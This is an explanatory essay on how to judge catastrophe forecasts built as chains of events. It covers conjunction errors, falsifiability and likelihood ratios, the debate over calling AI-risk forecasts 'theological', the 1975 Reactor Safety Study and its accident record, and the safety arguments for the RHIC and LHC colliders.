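# Telling catastrophe risk assessment from speculative theology when the forecast is a chain of political and technological events

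## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Catastrophe forecasting means estimating how likely a large disaster is, or when it might come. Some disasters have a base rate, which is how often events of that kind have happened. Geologists can date old eruptions, for instance, and insurers can count floods. Other disasters have never happened, so anyone who warns of one has to describe how it would happen, usually as a chain of events. For example, somebody invents a technology, governments react to it, people lose control of it, and a great many die. Warnings about nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence (AI) have often taken this form.

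Critics sometimes call such warnings not just wrong but theological, meaning roughly that no observation could count against them. Some chains of predicted events may deserve that label, while others with just as many steps and as frightening an end do not. It is difficult to tell them apart before the last event happens.

A scenario is a description of a sequence of events that might happen, with or without a probability. A forecast is a claim about how likely an event is or when it will happen. Confusing the two causes a good deal of trouble.

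### One chain, three claims

Take an invented scenario:

1. A company builds a cheap fleet of aircraft that cools the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere.
2. Governments come to rely on the fleet and abandon their targets for cutting emissions.
3. A war grounds the aircraft, and nobody gets them flying again in time.
4. The suppressed warming returns within a few years, harvests fail on several continents, and a tenth of humanity starves.

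Someone who tells this story may be making one of three claims. The first is only that the story could happen. This is a modal claim (a claim about what can, cannot or must happen), and "could" has several meanings, from "breaks no law of nature" to "nobody has ruled it out". The second is that each link is likely, where a link is a step judged on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. The third is that the whole chain is likely, which is a much stronger claim. An engineer who shows that aircraft can carry the particles has supported the first claim but has given almost no evidence about whether a tenth of humanity will starve.

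People easily move from the weak claim to the strong one. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Nordmann (2007) found writers on nanotechnology and human enhancement doing this within a single sentence. The "if" half presented an invention as merely possible, and the "then" half treated it as something society must prepare for. In one of his examples, if doctors could ever abolish ageing, withholding the treatment might fairly be called murder. Some advocates shortened this to the charge that anyone who questions the research today is complicit in murder, however remote its chance of success. Nordmann contrasts this with the warning that the Netherlands will flood if global warming continues. People who hear that warning still examine the "if", asking whether the warming will continue and whether anyone can stop it.

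### Multiplying the links

Call the four steps A, B, C and D, and write P(B | A) for the conditional probability of B given A, meaning the probability of B supposing that A has happened. The product rule then gives the probability of the whole chain:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A and B and C)

The rule holds for any four events, related or unrelated. If every factor is 80%, the probability of the chain is 64% after two links, 51% after three and 41% after four, so the whole chain probably won't happen even though each link is likely. A chain of four equal links is more likely than not only if each link is above about 84%, and a chain of ten requires about 93%. At 30% a link, which many people would call a serious possibility, the probability of a four-link chain is 0.81%.

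Each factor has to be conditional on the earlier events in the chain. Suppose governments have a 10% chance of abandoning their emissions targets without the aircraft and a 60% chance with them. The 60% belongs in the chain, and a critic who multiplies in the 10% makes the chain look six times less likely than it is. Forecasters can make the opposite mistake. Governments that depend on a fleet will guard it, build spares and sign treaties about it, so a long grounding might have a 20% chance when everyone's harvest depends on the aircraft and a 50% chance when few people care about them. A forecaster who uses the 50% ignores that people will see what is happening to them and react, which is common in political links.

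Even when calculated correctly, the product is the probability of only one path. If other paths lead to the same disaster, it is a lower bound on the disaster's probability. A tenth of humanity could also starve after a nuclear war, a huge eruption or the spread of a crop disease. If ten such paths each have a 1% chance, and no two can happen together, the disaster has a 10% chance, even though each path sounds far-fetched on its own. Adding details to one path makes that path less likely without changing the disaster's probability. So a critic who multiplies a long chain down to a tiny number has shown only that one path is unlikely. To show that the disaster is unlikely, the critic must also argue that the other paths are few or unlikely. A forecaster who thinks the disaster is likely must name those paths and estimate their probabilities.

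### Why a longer story can feel likelier

Adding a detail to a story can never make the story more probable. P(A and B) cannot exceed P(B), because B happens whenever A and B both happen. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called a judgment that breaks this rule a "conjunction fallacy" and looked for it among professional forecasters.

The 115 participants were attending a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A separate group estimated the probability that, in the same year, Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would completely suspend relations. Both groups answered on a nine-point scale that ran from less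 than 0.01% to 50% or more. The geometric mean, an average suited to numbers that differ by large factors, was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break. The analysts had rated the combination more than three times as probable as the break it included. A question about American oil consumption produced a smaller gap of the same kind, with estimates of 0.22% for a 30% drop in consumption and 0.36% for the drop together with a dramatic rise in prices.

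Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. An analyst who reads about an invasion of Poland thinks it would certainly lead to a suspension of US-Soviet diplomatic relations, and this high conditional probability raises the analyst's estimate that both will happen. Another of their experiments fits this account. They asked students which was more probable, that a man picked at random from a health survey had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. Of the students, 58% wrongly chose the second. When the question paired one man's heart attack with the age of another, unrelated man, the error rate fell to 29%.

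The Istanbul result does not quite show that the analysts were irrational, since none of them saw both versions and so none contradicted themselves. Perhaps the first group hadn't thought of Poland and the second group learned something from the question, in which case the short version produced too low an estimate. Still, the two averages cannot both be right, and the questions differed only in the added story. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer raises a different objection. He argues that many such errors disappear when experimenters ask about frequencies, such as how many men in a hundred, instead of probabilities. Collins goes through his dispute with Kahneman and Tversky point by point in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Asking about frequencies may work well for questions about heart attacks, but it helps less with a political chain, because there was only one 1983 and not a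 hundred to count.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and establishing that an outcome is feasible, but they warned against using them as the main way to assign probabilities. People who judge by stories overestimate the probability of an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps. They underestimate an equally probable outcome, such as the failure of a careful plan, that can come about in many ways that are each unlikely. One vivid chain of events can therefore make its own path to a disaster look too likely and draw attention away from the other paths.

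### What could count against a forecast

Critics who say that nothing could count against a forecast are applying a standard from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation could contradict it. Popper admired Einstein's relativity because it made risky predictions, such as the bending of light that astronomers confirmed in 1919. He thought the psychology of Freud and Adler could accommodate any human behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he also required people to agree beforehand on which observations would refute a theory, and he objected to patching a theory after a failed prediction, which he accused Marxists of doing.

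Popper went further and doubted that anyone could foretell history. He argued that science mostly yields conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". Astronomers can turn these into unconditional predictions of eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, but society is neither isolated nor repetitive. Nor can anyone know today what people will only discover tomorrow, which makes it hard to predict a chain of events that begins with an invention. If fully accepted, this argument would rule out reassuring forecasts as well as alarming ones. It has much less force against someone who spells out conditional links and puts a probability on each.

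Probabilities, though, do not fit the criterion of falsifiability. The philosopher Sober (2007), in *What Is Wrong with Intelligent Design?*, uses the example of a coin with a 50% chance of landing heads. Every finite run of tosses is logically consistent with that figure, even a hundred heads in a row. The same is true of any forecast above 0% and below 100%. If someone gives the aircraft chain a 41% chance, neither outcome would refute the forecast or be very surprising. Popper proposed treating a hypothesis as refuted when something very improbable under it occurs, but he accepted that the cut-off was a convention. Sober objects that good hypotheses often make the evidence improbable. Any exact sequence of twenty tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about one in a million, but twenty tosses always produce one of those sequences.

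Forecasts of human extinction are especially hard to test because nobody would be left to record an extinction. Anyone alive in 2101 could refute a forecast that humanity will certainly die out by 2100, but nobody could ever refute a forecast that humanity will certainly survive. If the forecast is a 10% chance of extinction, the only outcome anyone can record is survival, which the forecaster already considered 90% likely. Nobody can use extinctions to check the forecaster's calibration either, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur.

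The usual replacement for falsification is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely an observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds on the hypothesis before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it.

Suppose an analyst gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, to the hypothesis that governments will come to rely on the cooling aircraft. If it is true, she thinks there is a 60% chance that some large country drops an emissions target within five years of the first flights. If it is false, she puts that chance at 20%. If a country does drop its target, the ratio is 60 to 20, or 3, so her odds triple to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. If none does, the ratio is 40 to 80, or one half, so her odds halve to 1 to 8, a probability of 11%. Neither result would prove or disprove the hypothesis, but each would change how likely she thinks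 it is. She must write down the 60% and the 20% in advance, for the reason Popper gave.

The Istanbul question shows that we learn little about the probability of a rare event when it doesn't happen. The two superpowers did not suspend relations in 1983. A forecaster who had put the risk at 0.14% gave that outcome a probability of 99.86%, and one who had put it at 0.47% gave it 99.53%. The ratio between these probabilities is only 1.003, so the record is almost useless for choosing between the forecasts, even though one risk estimate is more than three times the other. Most of the evidence about a long chain of events therefore has to come from its earlier links.

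Those links must also be ones on which the forecaster and the sceptic make different predictions. Sober argues in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* that evidence favours one hypothesis over another and never confirms or disconfirms a probabilistic hypothesis on its own. He was criticising intelligent design, the claim that an intelligent designer made the complex features of living things. The claim that a designer made the vertebrate eye passes Popper's test, because it implies that vertebrates have eyes. But every rival account implies this too, so a biologist can't learn which is right by looking at an eye. A catastrophe scenario can also pass the test with a prediction that its rivals share. If everybody expects aircraft to get cheaper, a fall in their price is no evidence for the cooling scenario over the sceptic's view.

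Rival claims usually yield conflicting predictions only when combined with further assumptions, and Sober insists on independent evidence for those assumptions. Otherwise a defender can always invent one that fits. If no country drops its target, for example, the forecaster might reply that governments are relying on the fleet in secret, but would then need evidence of this other than the failed prediction. This standard still leaves room for early, half-formed ideas. Lutz, in *Intelligent Design Testability and Heuristics*, argues that untestable claims can guide work towards a testable theory, provided that their proponents fill in the specifics. For intelligent design, that would mean describing the designer.

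### What critics mean by "theology"

Some critics who call these forecasts theology mean that they resemble religious stories about the end of the world. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, compares fears about superintelligence (an AI system much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) with a six-stage pattern found in those stories: a soiled world, a prophecy, a time of tribulation, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue, and a utopia. Thelot finds a match at every stage and concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties. Religion News Service also compares the faithful, who escape the religious apocalypse, to the people who escape the technological one by aligning AI with human values.

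The likeness is real and may help explain why such stories spread, but it is poor evidence about whether they are true. Thelot's examples of the pattern include an asteroid that scientists divert at the last second, and the age of that plot is no reason for astronomers to stop tracking asteroids. The essay also lists more than 200 predicted dates for apocalyptic events, which is the start of a better argument. The list would give a damning base rate for today's forecasts if it were the right reference class, meaning the set of past events chosen as comparable to the one in question. Whether it is depends largely on whether today's forecasters reached their conclusions in the way the prophets did.

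Other critics use "theological" to describe a way of reaching conclusions. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say they mean a method nobody can test, not just a view that is wrong or sounds religious. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a related complaint without relying on that word. After reviewing 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, they argue that readers can neither prove nor disprove such futures, only judge their plausibility. Plausibility here means how well the available evidence supports a step, without a precise probability. Bareis and colleagues also distrust numbers, which they think make speculation seem objective.

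Bareis and colleagues are right that a product of four guesses is still a guess, and that writing it as 0.81% makes it look like a measurement. But no forecast short of certainty can be proved or disproved, including a good weather forecast. Readers also can't multiply the word "plausible" to get the probability of the whole chain. Four plausible steps might together have a 41% chance or less than a 1% chance, and a reader who has only the word can't tell which the author had in mind. Bareis and colleagues are more persuasive when they point out that almost none of the papers discuss the chips, money and politics that an uncontrollable AI would depend on. Researchers can look for evidence about these missing links.

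Much academic theology argues from stated premises and evidence, so these critics are using "theology" to mean a fault in method rather than a subject. An author can commit this fault while writing only about aircraft and harvests.

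## The Reactor Safety Study of 1975: a chain whose steps could be measured

In 1975 American utilities were running about 50 commercial nuclear power plants, and none had ever had an accident that released much radioactivity. Anyone who wanted the probability of a reactor disaster had to calculate it from the steps that would lead to one. The first full-scale attempt was the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call WASH-1400, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses American reactors. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team of 60 that spent three years and about four million dollars on it. The study became the standard example of sober risk assessment, although the NRC stopped endorsing its overall result within four years.

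The Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power, started the study in 1972. According to a history by the NRC, its officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts, at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and thought this might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. Across the 100 plants they expected by about 1980, that meant one chance in 200 of a melt each year. They also estimated that only one melt in 170 would kill more than ten people within a year. A reader who suspected bias could dispute the number at each step, and critics soon did.

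### Event trees and fault trees

A 1957 government study had described how bad a reactor accident could be but paid little attention to how likely it was, so it gave a scenario rather than a forecast. To estimate probabilities, the NRC team first had to limit the number of paths to a disaster, which it did using physics. A power reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb, because too little of its fuel is the kind of uranium that bombs need. Nearly all the radioactivity stays inside the fuel unless the fuel melts, and it melts only if it produces heat faster than the plant removes it. That can happen if cooling water escapes, or after a "transient", an upset that forces the reactor to shut down, because the fuel still gives off heat that the plant has to remove.

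These modal claims made the problem manageable, but the team admitted they could not prove they had found every path. They also left sabotage out of the total because nobody had a good way to estimate its probability. Sabotage depends on a deliberate decision, as do most links in a political forecast.

An event tree works forwards from one failure. The engineer lists the safety systems in the order the plant will need them, and the tree splits at each one into a branch where the system works and a branch where it fails. In the team's simplified example, a large pipe breaks and the plant then needs electric power, emergency cooling, equipment that removes radioactivity from the air, and an intact containment building. Four systems with two outcomes each give 16 paths. Some of these are impossible because nothing else works without electricity, and deleting them removes about half the paths.

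A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to the broken parts or human mistakes that could cause it. The safety systems need alternating current to drive them and direct current to control them, so losing either disables them. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of losing at least one is about 2 in 1,000. Alternating current fails only if the outside grid and the plant's own diesel generators both fail, so the engineer multiplies the probabilities of those two failures. The branches continue down to parts that have failure records. A typical tree had about 300 basic causes and 30,000 combinations of them that would disable the system.

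Reactors had run for too few years to supply most of these records, so the team borrowed many from coal and oil plants and chemical works. They included human error as well as mechanical failure. An operator might forget to open a manual valve about once in 100 times, while the valve itself would stick shut about once in 10,000.

### From a broken pipe to a release

One of the team's examples begins with a small break, half an inch to two inches across, in the cooling pipes of a pressurised water reactor, the most common American type. Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have happened and is rounded to a power of ten.

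| Step | Probability | Main source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| A small pipe breaks | 1 in 1,000 per reactor per year | Records of pipe failures |
| Emergency cooling fails and the core melts | 1 in 100 | Fault tree |
| The containment fails in a way that releases a great deal of radioactivity | 1 in 10 | Analysis of how a melting core behaves |
| The weather keeps the radioactive cloud concentrated | 1 in 10 | Weather records |
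| The wind carries it towards a dense population | 1 in 100 | Census data |

The product is a probability of 1 in a billion per reactor per year for an accident that would kill about 3,300 people within a year. The containment step has a probability of only 1 in 10 because the molten fuel would usually sink through the concrete floor, and the soil would trap most of the radioactivity.

Readers who distrust the fault tree can work out how much it affects the result. If the emergency cooling never worked, the estimated probability would be 100 times higher, or one in 10 million. The pipe, weather and population figures came largely from counting past events or things anyone could observe. The invented aircraft scenario has no such figures, because nobody has records of governments coming to rely on a cooling fleet.

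The team calculated the probabilities of about a thousand sequences that ended in a melted core, including this one, and added up the important ones. In the pressurised design, small breaks of this size contributed the most, at about 1 in 50,000 per reactor per year.

### When one cause disables several safeguards

The chance of several safeguards failing together can be found by multiplying their separate chances of failure only if the failures are independent. A single event, such as a fire or a manufacturing defect, can disable several safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

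A reactor stops its chain reaction by inserting control rods into the core, and the team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would fail together. One rod failed about once in 10,000 times. If the three fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 1/10,000 cubed, or one in a trillion. But suppose that in 1% of the cases where one rod fails, a shared cause has jammed the others too. The chance is then 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million, a million times higher. Adding a fourth rod would make the estimate that assumes independence 10,000 times smaller, but it would not change the estimate that includes a shared cause.

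The team had no data to choose between the two models' answers, one in a million and one in a trillion, so they took the geometric mean and got one in a billion. A review group appointed by the NRC wrote in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) that the arbitrariness of this calculation "boggles the mind". The group argued that the one-in-a-trillion model was absurd and that nothing justified treating the two models as equally far from the truth. An ordinary average of the same two numbers gives about one in two million, 500 times the team's figure.

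The final result was less affected than this suggests. Inspectors in Germany had once found the whole shutdown system of an American-designed reactor out of order during a test. From that failure and 659 reactor-years of experience, Lewis and colleagues calculated a failure rate only four to five times the study's estimate.

The team did look hard for shared causes elsewhere. They found, for example, that a large pipe break might throw a piece of a pump's flywheel into the emergency cooling system, and they raised the probability of that sequence accordingly. But they had judged large electrical fires unimportant, partly because plants were supposed to keep the cables of different safety systems apart. Then in March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through cables serving several systems. The NRC team estimated that such fires might add about 20% to the probability of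 a core melt. They concluded that this was within their margin of error and that their original judgment still held. That may have been true of the total, but they had not estimated the probability of such fires until one happened.

### The Lewis report

The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the review group, whose seven members included past critics and past defenders of the study. The group considered event trees and fault trees the best available tools for the job, and thought Rasmussen's team had produced the most complete picture of reactor accidents to date. It criticised the NRC because the agency's research and rules did not yet reflect its own study's finding that transients, small pipe breaks and human errors contributed much of the risk.

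Lewis's group could not tell whether the core melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that its uncertainty factor of five was too small. Many failure rates rested on very little data, and Rasmussen's team had not carried all the uncertainties through to the final estimate. The team had also studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without widening the range, though reactors differ. Lewis's group declined to offer a better factor. In a television interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen agreed that the team had understated the uncertainty.

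Industry analysts disputed part of this, but their own figures supported the main complaint. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* estimated that the study's average risk was 12 times too high and its error bars were 13 times too small.

Lewis and colleagues were more accepting of personal judgment than many critics of catastrophe forecasts. Much of the study relied on engineers' opinions about individual steps. The group compared these opinions to racetrack odds, which match the results remarkably well over time because the people setting them have seen many races. Opinions deserved much less trust where nobody had experience, as with the bursting of a reactor's main pressure vessel. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that any such calculation could give high confidence in a core melt rate far below the limit that experience had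 already set, which was then one melt in several hundred reactor-years.

The group was harshest about the executive summary, the only part that most politicians and journalists read. The summary's charts compared reactors with meteorites and air crashes by counting only deaths within a year of the event. For the worst accident, the main report estimated 3,300 such deaths, but also about 45,000 fatal cancers, at about 1,500 a year for some 30 years.

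On 18 January 1979 the NRC responded with a formal statement withdrawing its endorsement of the summary. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group that quotes the statement, the NRC also no longer considered the study's estimate of overall accident risk reliable.

### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure but stuck open, and cooling water drained through it for more than two hours. Emergency cooling started, but the operators misread their instruments, thought the system was too full, and cut the flow. About half the core melted. The containment held, and little radioactivity escaped.

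A transient had led to a small leak, which human error turned into a serious accident. The study had stressed all three contributors, and Lewis and colleagues had accused the NRC of neglecting them. Rasmussen's team had put the chance of a relief valve failing to close at about 1 in 100 each time it opened. According to the NRC's history, the accident rescued the study. The agency now uses the study's methods throughout its regulation of reactors.

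The team had foreseen the operators' role less well. Their trees mostly counted people who failed to do something, such as open a valve, and not people who turned down a working safety system because they misunderstood the situation. The reviewers had made the opposite mistake by listing the team's failure to credit operators with improvising as a major reason the study might be too pessimistic.

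The Three Mile Island accident was also evidence about the study's estimate of how often reactor cores melt. American commercial reactors had by then run for roughly 400 reactor-years. At the central estimate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt by that time was 2%. At one in 4,000, the top of the team's range, it was almost 10%. A melt was therefore nearly five times as likely at the higher rate, so the accident favoured that rate over the central estimate.

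### The record since

The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at Rasmussen's rate there should have been about one core melt. There have been three severe accidents, at Three Mile Island, at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, where the fuel melted in three reactors. The study covered only light-water reactors, which excludes Chernobyl's graphite design.

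| Reactors | Reactor-years (approximate) | Melts expected at 1 in 20,000 | Severe accidents | Cores melted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All power reactors | 20,000 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Light-water reactors | 16,000 | 0.8 | 2 | 4 |
| American reactors | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

A broader count would add smaller melts in other designs, such as Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966 and two at Saint-Laurent in France.

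The choice between the last two columns matters because of Fukushima. If the true rate were one in 20,000, there would be about a 19% chance of two or more light-water accidents in this much operation, so seeing two would not be very surprising. Four melted cores would have only about a 1% chance if each melted independently. The cores did not melt independently, because an earthquake cut off the grid and a single tsunami then flooded the backup generators. The NRC team had ranked the loss of both power supplies among the most important routes to a melt. But they had dismissed large waves as a negligible risk, since designers of coastal plants had to allow for the largest waves expected.

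The accident record can rule out gross errors in the estimate, but it can't distinguish a rate of one in 20,000 from one in 7,000. If the worldwide rate were one in a million, the chance of three accidents by now would be about one in a million. If it were one in 1,000, a count as low as three would be almost as improbable. The record is also an imperfect test because the estimate came from two American plants of the early 1970s, and the team warned against extending it beyond 100 plants or more than about ten years ahead. In addition, operators everywhere changed their equipment and training after each accident.

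Even so, the worldwide rate is three to five times the central estimate, depending on whether one counts accidents or cores. That is a respectable result for an estimate made before any large light-water plant had melted, though the team's range was barely wide enough to include the observed rate. The one-in-a-billion figure for the worst accident has had no such test, and for now the only evidence for it is the tree used to calculate it. The world adds a little over 400 reactor-years annually, so an accident that rare would happen about once in two million years.

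## The particle collider scare: checking what can and cannot happen

The engineers behind the reactor study knew that a core could melt and wanted to know how often one would. In 1999, people began to ask whether a new machine on Long Island could destroy the Earth. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) would smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. There were no failure records to consult, so physicists had to consider whether the disaster was possible at all. They did so again for the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which opened near Geneva in 2008.

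### Setting fire to the atmosphere

Physicists building the atomic bomb had faced a similar question in the 1940s. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, worried that the heat of an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released might then fuse more nuclei, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the case against a nuclear bomb setting the air on fire in 1946. Such a fire can spread only if the heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy as radiation, so they compared the two rates. When unsure of a quantity, they chose the more dangerous value, for instance by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they collide. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. According to the abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear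 Weapon*, the margin was thinner at very high temperatures, but only bombs much larger than those then planned could produce them.

The three physicists admitted that the air might burn in some more complicated way and asked for further work. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated what it would take to ignite the oceans. The water would need about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as it has, and the bomb would have to be hundreds of thousands of times more powerful than any ever exploded. This result is more reassuring than a bare "no" because it shows how far real conditions are from those needed for ignition.

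In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the bomb test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that number, and the 1946 paper contains nothing like it. Kent asked Hans Bethe, a leading figure in the wartime work, about the figure. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up and that it was "far, far too large".

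### What a dangerous strangelet would need

The first worry about RHIC was that it might make a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article, recounts how the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to calm this fear and then mentioned another object the collider might produce, the strangelet. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the press reported on it. Brookhaven National Laboratory, which runs RHIC, commissioned a review from four physicists, including Wilczek.

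In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues ruled out black holes. They supposed that all the energy of a collision gathered in the smallest possible space, and found that gravity would still be too weak to form a black hole by a factor of 10^22.

Strangelets took longer. Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, called up and down, and a strangelet would contain many "strange" quarks as well. A negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei, which are positively charged. It might absorb them and grow until it had converted the whole planet. For this to happen, four things would have to be true:

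1. Strange matter is stable in bulk.
2. Lumps small enough for a collider to make can last long enough to do harm.
3. The stable lumps have a negative charge.
4. Collisions between heavy nuclei can produce them.

Jaffe and colleagues thought each of these unlikely. Searches had found no stable strange matter. Theory suggested that small lumps would fall apart, that larger ones would be positively charged, and that collisions were a poor way to make either.

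The first three conditions concern the laws of nature and were either true or false long before anyone built a collider, so they have no base rate. Stronger forces between the quarks would tend to make strange matter negatively charged but also less stable, so multiplying separate estimates for the first and third conditions would overstate the risk.

### The cosmic-ray argument

Physicists wanted evidence beyond theories about matter that nobody had seen, so they looked at cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been causing violent collisions for billions of years. If such collisions could destroy planets or stars, astronomers should see the damage. They don't, so the chance of disaster per collision must be very small.

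One fear about RHIC was that a collision might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, and that the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. Jaffe and colleagues updated an earlier estimate that about 10^47 comparable collisions between iron nuclei had already occurred close enough for their effects to have reached us. RHIC was to produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years. Dividing RHIC's collisions by the natural ones gives an upper limit of 2 in 10^36 on the risk. For nuclei as heavy as gold, which are much rarer in cosmic rays, the limit is 2 in 10^26.

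Physicists used the Moon to assess the risk from strangelets because it has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. Iron nuclei from space have struck iron on its surface about 10^28 times, and the Moon is still made of ordinary matter. But the debris from these collisions keeps moving fast because the iron on the Moon is stationary when it is hit, so a strangelet might break up before it settled. In RHIC, two nuclei collide head-on, and the debris can end up almost at rest.

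Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, avoided this problem. Cosmic rays sometimes collide head-on in space, where any slow strangelets they produced would drift into clouds of gas and end up inside new stars. A dangerous strangelet would then make its star explode, much like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years. The three physicists used this rate to derive an upper limit of 2 in 100 million on the risk from ten years of RHIC, and concluded that the experiments were safe "beyond reasonable doubt".

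### Kent's objections

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, objected to treating these limits as sufficient reassurance, though he did not claim that RHIC was dangerous. A limit of 2 in 100 million means that the data cannot rule out a risk that large, although the true risk may be zero. Anyone who relies on the limit alone therefore has to ask whether a risk of that size would be acceptable. With six billion people then alive, it amounts to 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. By the same calculation, the most cautious limit from the Moon, 1 in 100,000, allows up to 60,000 expected deaths.

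The physicists had also misdescribed their own numbers. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the risk of catastrophe left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. That is 50 million decades, so if the risk equalled their limit of 2 in 100 million per decade, the expected number of catastrophes would be one.

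In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent examined the assumptions behind the limits. The figures for the Moon depend on iron being a fair substitute for gold in at least one of the two colliding nuclei. If only collisions between two very heavy nuclei make strangelets, too few such collisions have happened on the Moon to give any limit. The supernova argument fails if strangelets decay after, say, an hour, because they would vanish in space long before reaching a star but could still do their damage on Earth. Kent pointed out that data alone never yield a limit. A limit of one in a million is useful only if the chance that its assumptions are wrong is also about that small.

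After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues removed the reassuring descriptions and said they would not judge what level of risk was acceptable. They now relied on the theoretical arguments against the four conditions. They replied that odd enough assumptions can get around any limit, and that finding a gap in the argument from the Moon does not make a dangerous strangelet more likely. That is correct, and Kent accepted that most physicists found the theoretical case convincing. But as he understood it, the government had approved RHIC partly because of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

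### Black holes at the LHC

The cosmic-ray argument fit the LHC better because the LHC mainly collides protons, which are common in cosmic rays. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that more than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy had struck the Earth since it formed. The LHC would produce about 10^17 collisions in total in each of its two main detectors, so the equivalent of the whole experiment had already happened on Earth about 100,000 times.

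The earlier black-hole calculation had assumed ordinary gravity, but by then some physicists had proposed that space has extra dimensions, which might make gravity strong enough at tiny distances for the LHC to produce microscopic black holes. Stephen Hawking had argued in the 1970s that black holes evaporate, and by his reasoning ones this small would vanish almost instantly. But no experiment had been sensitive enough to detect the evaporation directly.

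Ellis and colleagues therefore asked what would happen if the black holes didn't evaporate. Cosmic rays would have produced such black holes too, and most would carry an electric charge, so the Earth would have stopped and collected billions of them with no visible effect. Only neutral ones could pass straight through. But the process that would neutralise a black hole relies on much the same physics as evaporation, so a black hole that was both stable and neutral would require a further departure from known laws. White dwarfs and neutron stars are also dense enough to stop even neutral black holes. Any that could consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed those stars, which astronomers still observe.

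Another law article, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), points out that the safety case kept changing as theorists undermined earlier versions. This resembles the patching that Popper disliked, and is a good reason to distrust anyone who called the first version conclusive. But the replacement was a better argument, because it held even if black holes did not evaporate and made a claim about old stars that astronomers could have disproved.

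RHIC began colliding nuclei in 2000, and the LHC began colliding protons in 2009. As with the Istanbul forecasts, the lack of a disaster since then is almost no evidence about a risk this small.

### Two meanings of "could"

People who said that RHIC could destroy the Earth might have meant that this was epistemically possible, meaning that nothing they knew ruled it out, or that it was physically possible, meaning that the laws of nature allow it. Only epistemic possibility changes as people learn. Stable strange matter is still epistemically possible, but nobody has yet discovered whether it is physically possible. Kent noted that if current theory is correct, the risk from RHIC was exactly zero, so a figure of 2 in 100 million measures how much the data leave open, rather than how often something happens, as a valve's failure rate does.

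The best evidence that something can happen is that it has happened before. The Three Mile Island accident showed that the core of a large power reactor can melt. A smaller-scale demonstration is also strong evidence if scaling up raises no new obstacle. Enrico Fermi's team showed in 1942 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, but this did not settle whether anyone could build a bomb.

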